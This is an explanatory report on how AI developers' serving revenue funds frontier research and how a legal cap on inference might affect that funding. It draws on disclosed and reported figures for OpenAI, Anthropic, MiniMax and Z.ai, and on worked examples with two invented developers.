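# Serving revenue and the financing of frontier AI training

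## What is serving revenue, and what would an inference cap restrict?

Serving revenue is the money an AI developer earns by running its models for customers. OpenAI earns it mainly through ChatGPT and Anthropic through its Claude models, and both companies spend heavily on building more capable successors. An inference cap would be a legal limit on the computing power developers may use to run models. Such a cap might slow research on the most capable ("frontier") models by taking away its funding, or it might leave customers with scarcer and more expensive AI while the research continues. The outcome depends largely on how developers pay for research.

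### Training, inference and serving

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Training is the computation that sets those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's output. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question. Serving is inference for outside users, whether they pay or not.

Developers also do a great deal of inference internally. Their staff use the models for their own work, and researchers use them to generate data for the next model. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and gets a reward for the good ones, needs so much inference that training and inference are hard to separate. A limit on all inference would therefore restrict this internal work, while a limit on serving would not. Here, "inference cap" means a limit on serving unless stated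 otherwise.

Research and development includes experiments, data generation and training models that are never released, as well as the final training run of a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final training runs. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers are 23 percent (MiniMax) and 12 percent (Z.ai), with wide margins of error. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published this work, puts OpenAI's spending on inference in 2024 at $1.8 billion. A developer short of money can therefore cut a lot of exploratory work before it has to give up the final run, though those cuts may remove work that its next model needed.

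The same chips can usually do all of this work. Until 2026, Google designed a single chip for both training and inference in every generation of its AI processors, the TPUs (Quartz, 2026). It has since split the line in two, but notes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads". A workload can still run on the chip that wasn't designed for it, though less efficiently. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in the papers for its planned stock-market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

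A sizeable exception is serving by cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which run developers' models in their own data centres and sell access to them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may have no operational control over the cloud companies' chips, in which case it cannot switch them to research.

### How customers pay, and where the money goes

Many business customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, so their bills rise with use. Individuals more often pay a fixed monthly subscription, so the developer bears the extra cost of heavy use. Usage-based payment brings in most of Anthropic's revenue, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

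Customers can also buy through a cloud company, which bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that such sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. They make revenue figures hard to compare because developers record them differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue, records the cloud company's share as an expense and also pays for the chips. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only $20 of such a sale and paid nothing for the chips.

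Free users bring in no direct revenue but still use chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude accounted for up to $640 million of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. If serving were capped, free use would be an obvious candidate for cuts, because the developer would lose no immediate sales, though it could lose some future customers.

An invented developer, Alder, shows how the lines of an income statement fit together.

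| Alder's year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | 10 |
| Cost of serving paying customers | −4 |
| **Gross profit** | **6** |
| Research and development | −9 |
| Sales, administration, partner fees and free use | −2 |
| **Operating loss** | **−5** |

Alder charges its paying customers $10 billion and spends $4 billion on the chips and power needed to answer them, which leaves a gross profit of $6 billion. It loses money overall because it spends $9 billion on research. Its research coverage, meaning gross profit divided by research spending, is 6/9, or 67 percent. This ratio overstates how much of the research customers fund, because gross profit also has to cover $2 billion of other costs. That leaves only $4 billion for research, and the remaining $5 billion has to come from somebody other than customers.

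Two reporting practices can make such a company look better than it is. One is quoting a run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. If Alder sold $1.3 billion in December, it could announce a run rate of $15.6 billion, although it booked $10 billion in the year. The other is how the company divides the cost of shared chips between serving and research. If Alder's accountants moved $1 billion of chip costs from serving to research, its gross profit would rise to $7 billion and its research coverage to 70 percent, but its operating loss would not change. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides this split.

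### Three sources of money for training

Alder can pay for its research with money from customers, from investors and lenders, or from a parent company with other businesses. The last two sources together are outside capital. For any year the sums have to balance:

research spending = gross profit − other operating costs + outside capital used

For Alder this is 9 = 6 − 2 + 5. Outside capital here includes unspent money from earlier years, so a developer can keep spending for some time after investors stop funding it.

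Investors buy shares in the hope of later profits. Lenders want interest and repayment. Sometimes the borrower is a separate company that buys chips with the loan and rents them to the developer. Several frontier developers have parent companies that supply computing power. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use computing power that Google and Meta own and pay for partly with advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent and rent nearly all their chips.

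The sources of funding are connected. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes an infographic OpenAI published of its "Compute Flywheel", in which more computing power leads to better products, which lead to more revenue. Investors who believe in the flywheel are putting in money in expectation of future serving revenue. Each sale therefore helps fund research both directly and by giving investors a reason to put in more. Parent companies depend less on serving revenue, because they can pay for research out of advertising even if nobody buys their chatbots. A cap would affect that funding too if lawmakers wrote it broadly enough to cover the models that choose advertisements, and Epoch AI warns that the line between these firms' frontier AI and their core business is not clean.

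### The forms a cap could take

Current law offers no model for an inference cap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act, a US executive order that is no longer in force and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice. All three base their thresholds on the computing power used in training, and none attaches a duty to inference. Anyone proposing an inference cap would therefore have to decide several design questions from scratch, and those decisions would change the cap's financial effects.

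A cap can be a total quota for a developer or country, or a limit per system. Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay Keep the Future Human gives an example of a limit per system, with 10^20 FLOP/s for running an AI and 10^27 FLOP for training it. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second.) His aim is to prevent runaway superintelligence, and the effect on sales would depend on what counts as one system. At the peak speed that Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, 10^20 FLOP/s is about 50,000 chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, perhaps half of them used for inference. The limit would stop more than nine-tenths of ChatGPT's serving if all of ChatGPT were one system, but ordinary serving would never come near it if every customer's session were a separate system. A total quota doesn't depend on this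 definition, so its effect on revenue is simpler to judge.

The level of a cap matters as much as its form. A cap below present use would reduce sales immediately. A cap above present use would leave current customers and research budgets unaffected but limit growth, and fast-growing companies can reach that limit quickly. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by electrical power, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If serving grew at that pace, a cap at twice the present level would bind in less than eight months. Until then, it could affect research only through forecasts, because investors and lenders who had counted on the growth would have to reconsider.

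Investors also respond to how long they expect a cap to last. Suppose a cap halves Alder's gross profit, from $6 billion to $3 billion a year, and Alder has an extra $6 billion in the bank. It can use that money to keep research spending at its previous level for two years, and if everybody expects the cap to end by then, investors have little reason to leave. A lasting cap of the same size would lower the company's value.

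The effect of a cap also depends on whether training is limited too. Developers book much of their computing capacity years ahead, before they know what customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. Many of the contracts are take-or-pay, so the developer owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. If serving were capped and training were not, a developer would have chips that it had to pay for and could lawfully use only for research. Its research compute could then rise while its income fell, at least until the money ran out. A limit on training would prevent this and leave the chips idle. Some proposals focus first on training or research. Aaron Scher and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), limit training and further training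 of existing models. The think tank IFP would encourage developers to move computing power from automated AI research to inference if that research became dangerous enough.

All of these designs, except a limit on every use of the chips, require someone to distinguish serving from research on a shared fleet. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track large uses of inference, but says this is more intrusive than watching for big training runs because the monitor has to learn what the computation is for. Ansari judges that fifteen of twenty monitoring and enforcement mechanisms for inference rely on technology already in commercial use, but finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself and wants to cheat, which is a serious gap for an international cap.

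### The two predictions

The disagreement is sharpest over a lasting cap on total serving, set below what customers would otherwise buy, with no limit on training. Research under such a cap should be compared with the research developers would have done in the same period without it. A before-and-after comparison would mislead, because research could keep growing yet fall far short of its former path.

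The starvation prediction is that an inference cap would substantially shrink research at frontier developers. Developers would sell less and earn less gross profit, and investors, expecting smaller sales for years, would not make up the difference. If the cap reduces Alder's gross profit by $3 billion and outside capital stays at $5 billion, research spending falls from $9 billion to $6 billion. If investors also provide less capital, research spending falls by more than $3 billion.

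According to the rationing prediction, an inference cap would hurt users, while well-funded developers would keep training models. With less serving to sell, developers would raise prices, tighten usage limits and end free access, and the remaining capacity would go to those who can pay most. Alder could still fund its research if higher prices kept its gross profit near $6 billion on a smaller volume, or if investors or a parent company provided the missing $3 billion because they want the next model regardless of this year's sales.

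The two predictions overlap, because a cap could raise prices and shrink research together. It could also deprive independent developers of funding while leaving those with wealthy parent companies untouched. In that case, fewer developers would control the frontier, and neither prediction would be right as stated. The predictions differ on what would happen to research at the best-funded developers. Higher prices for users would not show which is right, since both sides can expect them.

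Research coverage is the natural first thing to check, because a developer whose customers pay for a tenth of its research has little to lose directly. It cannot decide the question alone, because low coverage also means heavy dependence on investors, who may be the first to react. It is more informative to look at what investors, lenders and parent companies have done when a developer's sales fell short of forecast. Funding cuts would favour starvation, while continued funding would favour rationing.

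A quota's effect on revenue also depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. A developer that sells less at a higher price takes in more revenue than before if elasticity is below one, and less if it is above one. Because developers compete, a quota on only one of them sends its customers to the others, whereas a quota that binds every developer lets them all raise prices.

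Past chip shortages also show which use a developer protects. Anthropic reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, yet Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. This fits the rationing prediction only loosely, because Anthropic's revenue was growing about fourteenfold over the year and it did not have to choose between funding research and staying solvent.

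Work on international agreements has so far helped little with this. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals, two of which include a strict limit on processing speed, and ask where enforcement would fail. They consider only technical feasibility, not commercial effects.

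## How much of developers' research spending does serving revenue cover?

The share of research spending that serving revenue covers differs widely between developers, and at Anthropic it rose sharply within a year. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 equalled 29 percent of its research and development spending. Anthropic's gross profit equalled about a tenth of such spending in the first half of 2025 and exceeded it a year later. At MiniMax and Z.ai, the share was at most about a tenth.

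These figures vary in reliability. Anthropic's come from the listing papers it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026 and amended a week later. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which is based on audited statements that Zitron, a journalist, saw and the Financial Times independently verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) treats the OpenAI figures as reported rather than filed, which seems right.

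The largest losses in the news come largely from accounting charges rather than research spending. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 included a $72.4 billion charge because a rise in the company's valuation had increased the value of the shares it might owe to investors. OpenAI's 2025 accounts contain a similar charge of $41.55 billion. Because neither company actually spent this money, operating loss is a better guide than net loss to how much outside capital a developer needs.

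### OpenAI's research bill outgrew its gross profit

OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and had a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, which is mainly the cost of serving. That left a gross profit of $5.57 billion, enough to cover 29 percent of the $19.18 billion it spent on research and development. In 2024, its gross profit of $1.05 billion covered 13 percent of the $7.81 billion it spent on research.

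The 29 percent figure is generous because it leaves out OpenAI's other operating costs. In 2025 OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing and $1.57 billion on administration, which together exceeded its gross profit by $1.73 billion. If gross profit went to these costs first, none was left for research, and outside capital had to cover all of the research and some of the selling costs. Counting research first, as the 29 percent figure does, makes sense only if OpenAI could have earned the same revenue without sales and marketing. That spending presumably brought in some of the revenue.

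The share of OpenAI's research spending covered by its gross profit more than doubled in a year, to 29 percent, but the company needed more money from investors than before. Gross profit rose by $4.5 billion while research spending rose by $11.4 billion, so the uncovered part doubled from $6.8 billion to $13.6 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If research spending also tripled, gross profit would have to reach nearly $17 billion to keep coverage at 29 percent.

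Without any gross profit, OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 would have been $26.5 billion instead of $20.9 billion, or about a quarter larger. For direct funding, this supports the rationing prediction, because most of the money for OpenAI's research already came from elsewhere. But the investors who provided that money were paying for a business they expected to grow, and one year's accounts cannot show what they would have done without that expectation.

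### Anthropic's customers took over the research bill within a year

Anthropic started further behind, with revenue of $1.16 billion and serving costs of $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025, which left about $140 million for everything else. In the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, its revenue was $16.29 billion and its serving costs were $2.38 billion, for a gross profit of $13.9 billion. Its operating loss shrank from $2.14 billion to $693 million.

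Tom's Hardware estimates the cost of computing for research but does not give total research spending, which also includes researchers' pay. Research in the first half of 2026 cost at least $5.93 billion, the estimate for computing alone, and at most about $11.5 billion. The upper limit is what remains for research and administration together after subtracting $2.38 billion for serving and about $3.1 billion for partner fees and marketing from total operating costs of $16.98 billion (revenue plus the operating loss).

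Serving revenue therefore covered between 121 and 235 percent of research spending. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives research spending of $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion and coverage of 6 to 12 percent.

The range for 2026 is wide, but all of it lies above 100 percent. The reason is simple arithmetic:

operating loss = research spending + other operating costs − gross profit

A developer's gross profit exceeds its research spending whenever its other operating costs exceed its operating loss. Anthropic's partner fees and marketing alone were more than four times its operating loss, so its gross profit must have exceeded its research spending, regardless of exactly how much it spent on research.

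Anthropic also does well on the stricter measure that OpenAI fails, which counts only the customer revenue left after all non-research costs. That remainder covered all but $693 million of Anthropic's research spending, or 88 to 94 percent of it. A year earlier, the operating loss was about as large as the highest possible figure for research spending, so the remainder covered almost none of it. According to a calculation by the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, by June 2026 Anthropic had used only $9.4 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding.

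Epoch AI used press reports from before Anthropic's IPO filing to estimate the company's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion, inference at $2.7 billion and research computing at $4.1 billion. On those figures, the revenue left after inference would cover about 44 percent of research computing, before counting researchers' pay. Epoch AI called its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative". Its revenue estimate was close to the $4.59 billion that Anthropic later reported, but the $9.7 billion it assumed for total costs was too low. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives an operating loss of $8.06 billion for the year, which implies total costs of $12.6 billion, or $11.1 billion without a $1.5 billion legal settlement.

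Coverage rose so fast because revenue grew fourteenfold, while serving costs only slightly more than doubled and research spending grew about fivefold. Anthropic had booked most of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so its computing bill did not rise when demand unexpectedly rose. Revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware adds that a chip shortage may have kept serving costs down, because Anthropic could not serve every willing customer. In that case, part of the 85 percent gross margin reflects scarcity, and the margin could shrink once more chips arrive.

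Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent to $17 billion in the third quarter, after growing by 144 percent in the second, according to the amended filing cited in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Computing costs grew much faster than revenue, from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to the $9.86 billion given in *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which sells data to investors. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after making its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter.

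Anthropic mainly blames its short-term purchases of computing power, which cost much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It bought $5 billion worth, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, which is about half of its computing bill for the quarter. It also took a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Excluding that charge, its costs still rose by $4.9 billion from the previous quarter, while its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. The extra sales were therefore much less profitable than the average sale had been, unless Anthropic used a good part of the extra computing power for research.

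Coverage still almost certainly stayed above 100 percent in the third quarter. If partner fees and marketing took the same share of revenue as in the first half, they came to about $3.2 billion, far more than the operating loss. Coverage is less certain to stay above 100 percent in the future. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* quotes Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, who thinks Anthropic could return to profit for a quarter or two before slipping back into losses.

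### MiniMax and Z.ai, and the four developers together

The two Chinese developers resemble OpenAI in 2024, on a far smaller scale. MiniMax took in $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $314 million, including $142 million on research computing and $38 million on inference, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai took in $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent $312 million, including $183 million on research computing and $9 million on inference.

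Subtracting inference costs from revenue gives a rough gross profit of $15 million for MiniMax and $18 million for Z.ai, or 11 percent and 10 percent of their spending on research computing. The full share covered was probably lower, because both serving and research have costs besides computing. Counting all staff pay as research spending lowers the figures to 8 percent and 7 percent, though this overstates research pay.

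| $ million | Revenue | Serving cost | Gross profit | Research | Research coverage | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3,700 | 2,650 | 1,050 | 7,810 | 13% | 8,780 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13,070 | 7,500 | 5,570 | 19,180 | 29% | 20,920 |
| Anthropic, first half 2025 | 1,160 | 1,020 | 140 | 1,200–2,200 | 6–12% | 2,140 |
| Anthropic, first half 2026 | 16,290 | 2,380 | 13,910 | 5,930–11,500 | 121–235% | 693 |
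| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 53 | 38 | 15 | at least 142 | at most 11% | 261 |
| Z.ai, first half 2025 | 27 | 9 | 18 | at least 183 | at most 10% | 285 |

The table compares different periods, so it cannot show how far apart OpenAI and Anthropic are today. OpenAI's latest full accounts end in December 2025, before the two quarters in which Anthropic's revenue more than tripled. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's coverage was no better than MiniMax's or Z.ai's.

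Anthropic is thus the only one of the four developers whose customers demonstrably pay for frontier research, and it could lose the most research money directly if a cap reduced its sales. For the other three, serving revenue in the periods shown mattered mostly because it gave investors a reason to expect more revenue later.

### How computing power divides between serving and research

Serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. These are upper limits because the calculation treats the whole serving cost as computing, and it may include other expenses. The share fell even though Anthropic earned far more from serving than before.

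At OpenAI, by contrast, inference's share of computing costs rose. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, or 26 percent of its computing costs, and that the share was roughly half in 2025. The 2024 estimate relied on documents OpenAI had given investors in September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter. OpenAI's audited cost of revenue for 2024 was higher, at $2.65 billion. If all of that was inference, the share was about 35 percent.

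According to Zitron's figures, OpenAI paid Microsoft, then its largest supplier of computing power, $17.2 billion in 2025. It recorded $10.59 billion (62 percent) of this as research and development and $6.05 billion (35 percent) as cost of revenue. These payments suggest that research may still have had the larger share, but they don't refute Epoch AI's estimate of an even split, because OpenAI may have divided the chips it rented from other suppliers differently.

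Devoting more chips to customers does not necessarily mean that serving revenue covers more of a developer's research spending. OpenAI devoted a larger share of its chips to serving than Anthropic did, but serving revenue covered much less of its research spending because it earned $1.74 for each dollar of serving cost in 2025, while Anthropic earned $6.84 in the first half of 2026. At those prices, the same cap on serving compute would cost Anthropic several times as much revenue per chip as it would cost OpenAI. MiniMax spent 21 percent of its total spending on computing on inference and Z.ai spent 5 percent, so a cap based on their present use would free few chips for research.

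Final training runs account for only about 10 to 23 percent of research computing at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. For most models, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the run by calculating how many hours of chip time its arithmetic operations would take and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They assumed that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their theoretical maximum speed during the main part of training.

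Epoch AI estimated the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from the number of chips and the length of the run, because it had better evidence about the data centre than about the number of operations. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. For example, 70,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour would have cost about $400 million.

MiniMax's 23 percent depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that accounts for about 40 percent of the estimated training compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, close to the other two. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed research computing includes only services bought from outside, not its own machines. All three figures are shares of spending, and final runs account for a larger share of computation because chips stand idle less often during them than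 during experiments.

OpenAI's gross profit in 2024 was about twice the $500 million that Epoch AI estimates it spent on final training runs, but it covered only 13 percent of the whole research budget. Whether customers "pay for training" therefore depends on whether training means only the final runs or all research.

### Free use, internal use, resellers and stock pay

The accounts mix several kinds of cost, and some of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may come from bookkeeping.

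The cost of free use is one example. Anthropic's accounts include only paying customers in serving cost. They appear to count free access under sales and marketing, because Tom's Hardware's figures for that line match the sixteenfold growth it reports only if free access is included. Zitron's figures do not show where OpenAI puts free use. Only $527 million of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft counted as sales and marketing, which is little for a company with around a billion users, so much of the cost of free use may be in cost of revenue. If $2 billion of OpenAI's $7.5 billion cost of revenue went on free users, excluding it would raise gross profit to $7.57 billion, enough to cover 39 percent of research spending, but would not change the operating loss.

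Anthropic's research line also includes the cost of inference for its own staff. Some of this is research, such as when a model writes code for an experiment, but an accountant's use of Claude would be an ordinary office cost at any other company. Actual research spending is therefore somewhat lower than the research line.

Moving chip costs from serving to research, which raised Alder's coverage, always brings the ratio closer to 100 percent. If OpenAI had booked $2 billion of its 2025 serving costs as research, its coverage would have risen from 29 to 36 percent. The same change would lower Anthropic's ratio, which is already above 100 percent. However the two companies divide chip costs between serving and research, Anthropic's coverage stays above 100 percent and OpenAI's stays below it.

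Reseller fees matter more. Anthropic counts the cloud companies' fees as revenue, so its gross profit includes money it never keeps. OpenAI's did not before 2026. Subtracting the fees would make the comparison more equal. Tom's Hardware subtracts both the fees and marketing costs, which leaves Anthropic 66 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 85. Research coverage then falls to between 93 and 181 percent, so customers may not have covered all of Anthropic's research spending. Coverage is still at least three times OpenAI's figure for 2025.

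Paying employees in shares, by contrast, adds to both Anthropic's operating loss and its research line but uses no cash. Without stock pay and the donation charges, Anthropic had an operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026 and $4.1 billion in the first nine months. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over those nine months, according to Sacra. This is why thezvi calls the company profitable for the purposes that matter most.

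Stock pay should, however, be counted when asking who pays for research. Researchers who accept shares in place of salary are funding the research themselves in the hope that the shares will be worth something, and existing shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. Stock pay is outside capital supplied by staff, and like other outside capital, it depends on what people expect the company to earn in future.

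Some of the revenue is also less secure than it looks. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than the operating loss for the period. Blocking these customers earlier might have cost Anthropic less than this, because demand exceeded its capacity and it could have sold some of what they used to others.

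### Does each model pay for itself?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in interviews that an AI developer's yearly accounts make its business look worse than it is, because they combine the current model's earnings with the cost of the next, much more expensive model. Each model, treated as a separate investment, may earn more than it cost even while the company as a whole loses more money every year.

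Another invented developer, Birch, shows how this can happen. Each of its models earns twice its development cost in the year after development. Each new model costs five times as much as the last, until costs level off in the fourth year.

| Birch's year | Gross profit from the current model ($ billion) | Cost of developing the next ($ billion) | Result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
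| 2 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | +25 |

Birch never develops a model that loses money, but it needs more outside capital each year until the fourth. Its research coverage in the second and third years is only 40 percent. In general, if a model earns *m* times its development cost and each model costs *g* times as much as the last, then

research coverage = *m* / *g*

For Birch this is 2/5. Low coverage can therefore mean either that models don't pay for themselves or that the developer is increasing its research spending very fast, and one can't tell which from a single year's accounts. With accounts for two consecutive years, one can tell at least roughly by comparing the second year's gross profit with the first year's research spending.

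OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was too small to cover all of its research spending from the year before. The profit was $5.57 billion, or 71 percent of the $7.81 billion spent on research in 2024, and sales and administration used up all of it. Comparing profit with the previous year's research is a simplification, since some of the 2024 research will have helped models that OpenAI was still selling in 2026, and some of the 2025 profit came from models that it finished developing that year. Gross profit in 2025 was about eleven times the estimated cost of the final training runs alone.

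The wider definition of cost is more sensible. A developer cannot do the final run without first experimenting to work out what to run, and a method that ignores failed experiments and unreleased models will make almost any research business look profitable. MiniMax's gross profit does not cover its training costs even on the narrow definition. Denain and Wu estimate that its final training runs cost about $32 million, and its gross profit over nine months was about half that.

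Anthropic, by contrast, passes under the wide definition, because it earned back its entire 2025 research spending in the first half of 2026. Its total operating costs in 2025 were $12.6 billion. Subtracting the legal settlement and only the first half's serving costs leaves $10.1 billion, so research that year must have cost less than this. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $13.9 billion in gross profit, or about $10.8 billion after partner fees and marketing.

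For the previous round, it is less clear that Anthropic's gross profit in 2025 covered its research spending in 2024. Its total costs in 2024 were about $3.4 billion, and its gross profit in 2025 was about $1.8 billion if Epoch AI's 40 percent margin is right. That profit covered the research only if research made up no more than about half of total costs, which is possible but far from certain. The strong result for 2026 comes from one unusually large jump in revenue, so later generations may not all do as well.

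A more serious problem is that models have a short commercial life. An AI developer that stops training will soon have an outdated product, whereas a factory owner can live off existing factories for years. In September 2026 Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, which it said cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent, and Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, which it said made typical workloads about 25 percent cheaper. Nolan reports that price reductions on new versions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before.

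Customers also switch developers when another has a better model. Thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter largely to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and expects growth to recover with Opus 5.5. He also mentions data retention rules and seasonal effects as possible causes. Anthropic says in its filing that releasing increasingly capable models is essential to attracting customers and growing revenue.

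Competitors can shorten a model's life further by copying it. Denain and Wu point out that if most research money goes into finding out what works, a rival that learns this from the leader can get similar results for much less money. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to help train its own models.

If a developer has to keep training new models to keep its customers, then part of its spending on the next model is a cost of this year's revenue, and Amodei's method puts it in the wrong place. Birch could not stop training after its third year and keep collecting $50 billion a year, because it would have to keep paying for replacement models to stay in business. The accounts cannot show how much of the research budget goes to replacement and how much to growth.

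The share of research spending that serving revenue covers also depends on what competitors do. A developer that slowed its research alone would lose customers to the others. If all developers slowed together, they could sell each model for longer and earn more from it. A cap on inference but not training wouldn't have this benefit, because models would become outdated as quickly as before and developers would have fewer sales from which to recover their costs.

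## How do revenue forecasts turn into capital and computing contracts?

AI developers order computing power long before they know how much customers will pay for it, so their research depends on revenue forecasts as well as revenue. A developer uses its current sales and growth rate to support a forecast. Investors use the forecast to estimate what the company is worth, while lenders and credit-rating agencies use it to judge whether the company can repay its debts. Money from investors and lenders then backs orders for chips and data centres, which at Anthropic typically come into use 12 to 18 months later. If sales grow as expected, the developer can support a larger forecast and place larger orders.

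In December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little computing capacity, and may not earn enough to pay for the capacity if it orders too much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile, a level he expects actual growth to exceed nine times out of ten.

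### What a growth forecast is worth

To an investor, a company is worth what its future profits are worth today. A dollar of profit next year is worth less than a dollar now, because the investor has to wait for it and may never get it. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year (the discount rate), they will pay 91 cents today for a dollar they expect in one year and 83 cents for a dollar in two years.

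At a 10 percent discount rate, a company with a constant annual profit of $10 billion is worth $10 billion/0.10, or $100 billion. If its profit instead grows by 50 percent a year for five years and then stays flat, it is worth about $611 billion.

| Year | Profit ($ billion) | Value today ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 75.9 | 47.2 |
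| All later years | 75.9 a year | 471.5 |
| **Total** | | **about 611** |

Growth accounts for $511 billion of this, or 84 percent. A permanent cap that froze profit at $10 billion would remove all of that value without reducing current profit. A two-year freeze followed by the same growth would lower the company's value by only about 15 percent. Investors may therefore care more about how long a cap will last than about how much it initially cuts sales. The example assumes that a cap on serving also stops profit from growing, but higher prices might let profit keep growing.

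Investors in AI developers count on growth of this order. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent, to justify the $965 billion at which investors valued it in May 2026. Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026 was well above that, but as PitchBook points out, no disclosure can confirm the revenue. To reach PitchBook's range from the third quarter's pace of about $68 billion a year, revenue would have to grow by roughly 50 to 65 percent a year.

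If a cap held Anthropic's serving compute at its present level, the company would have to earn five to seven times as much from each chip to reach those figures. That is conceivable, since its revenue per dollar of computing rose about fivefold between early 2025 and mid-2026. But a similar rise would be harder to achieve again, because the company started that period with a gross margin of only 12 percent, and competitors that are also improving their models will push prices down.

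Lenders gain nothing extra if the company grows tenfold, so they worry mainly about the forecast scenarios in which it cannot pay. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its riskier debt trades at an interest rate of around 8.5 percent. A cap that removed most of the expected growth but left enough income to cover the debts would hurt shareholders much more than lenders.

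### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion before fees, of which it received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private placement at the same price, bringing the total raised to $119.5 billion.

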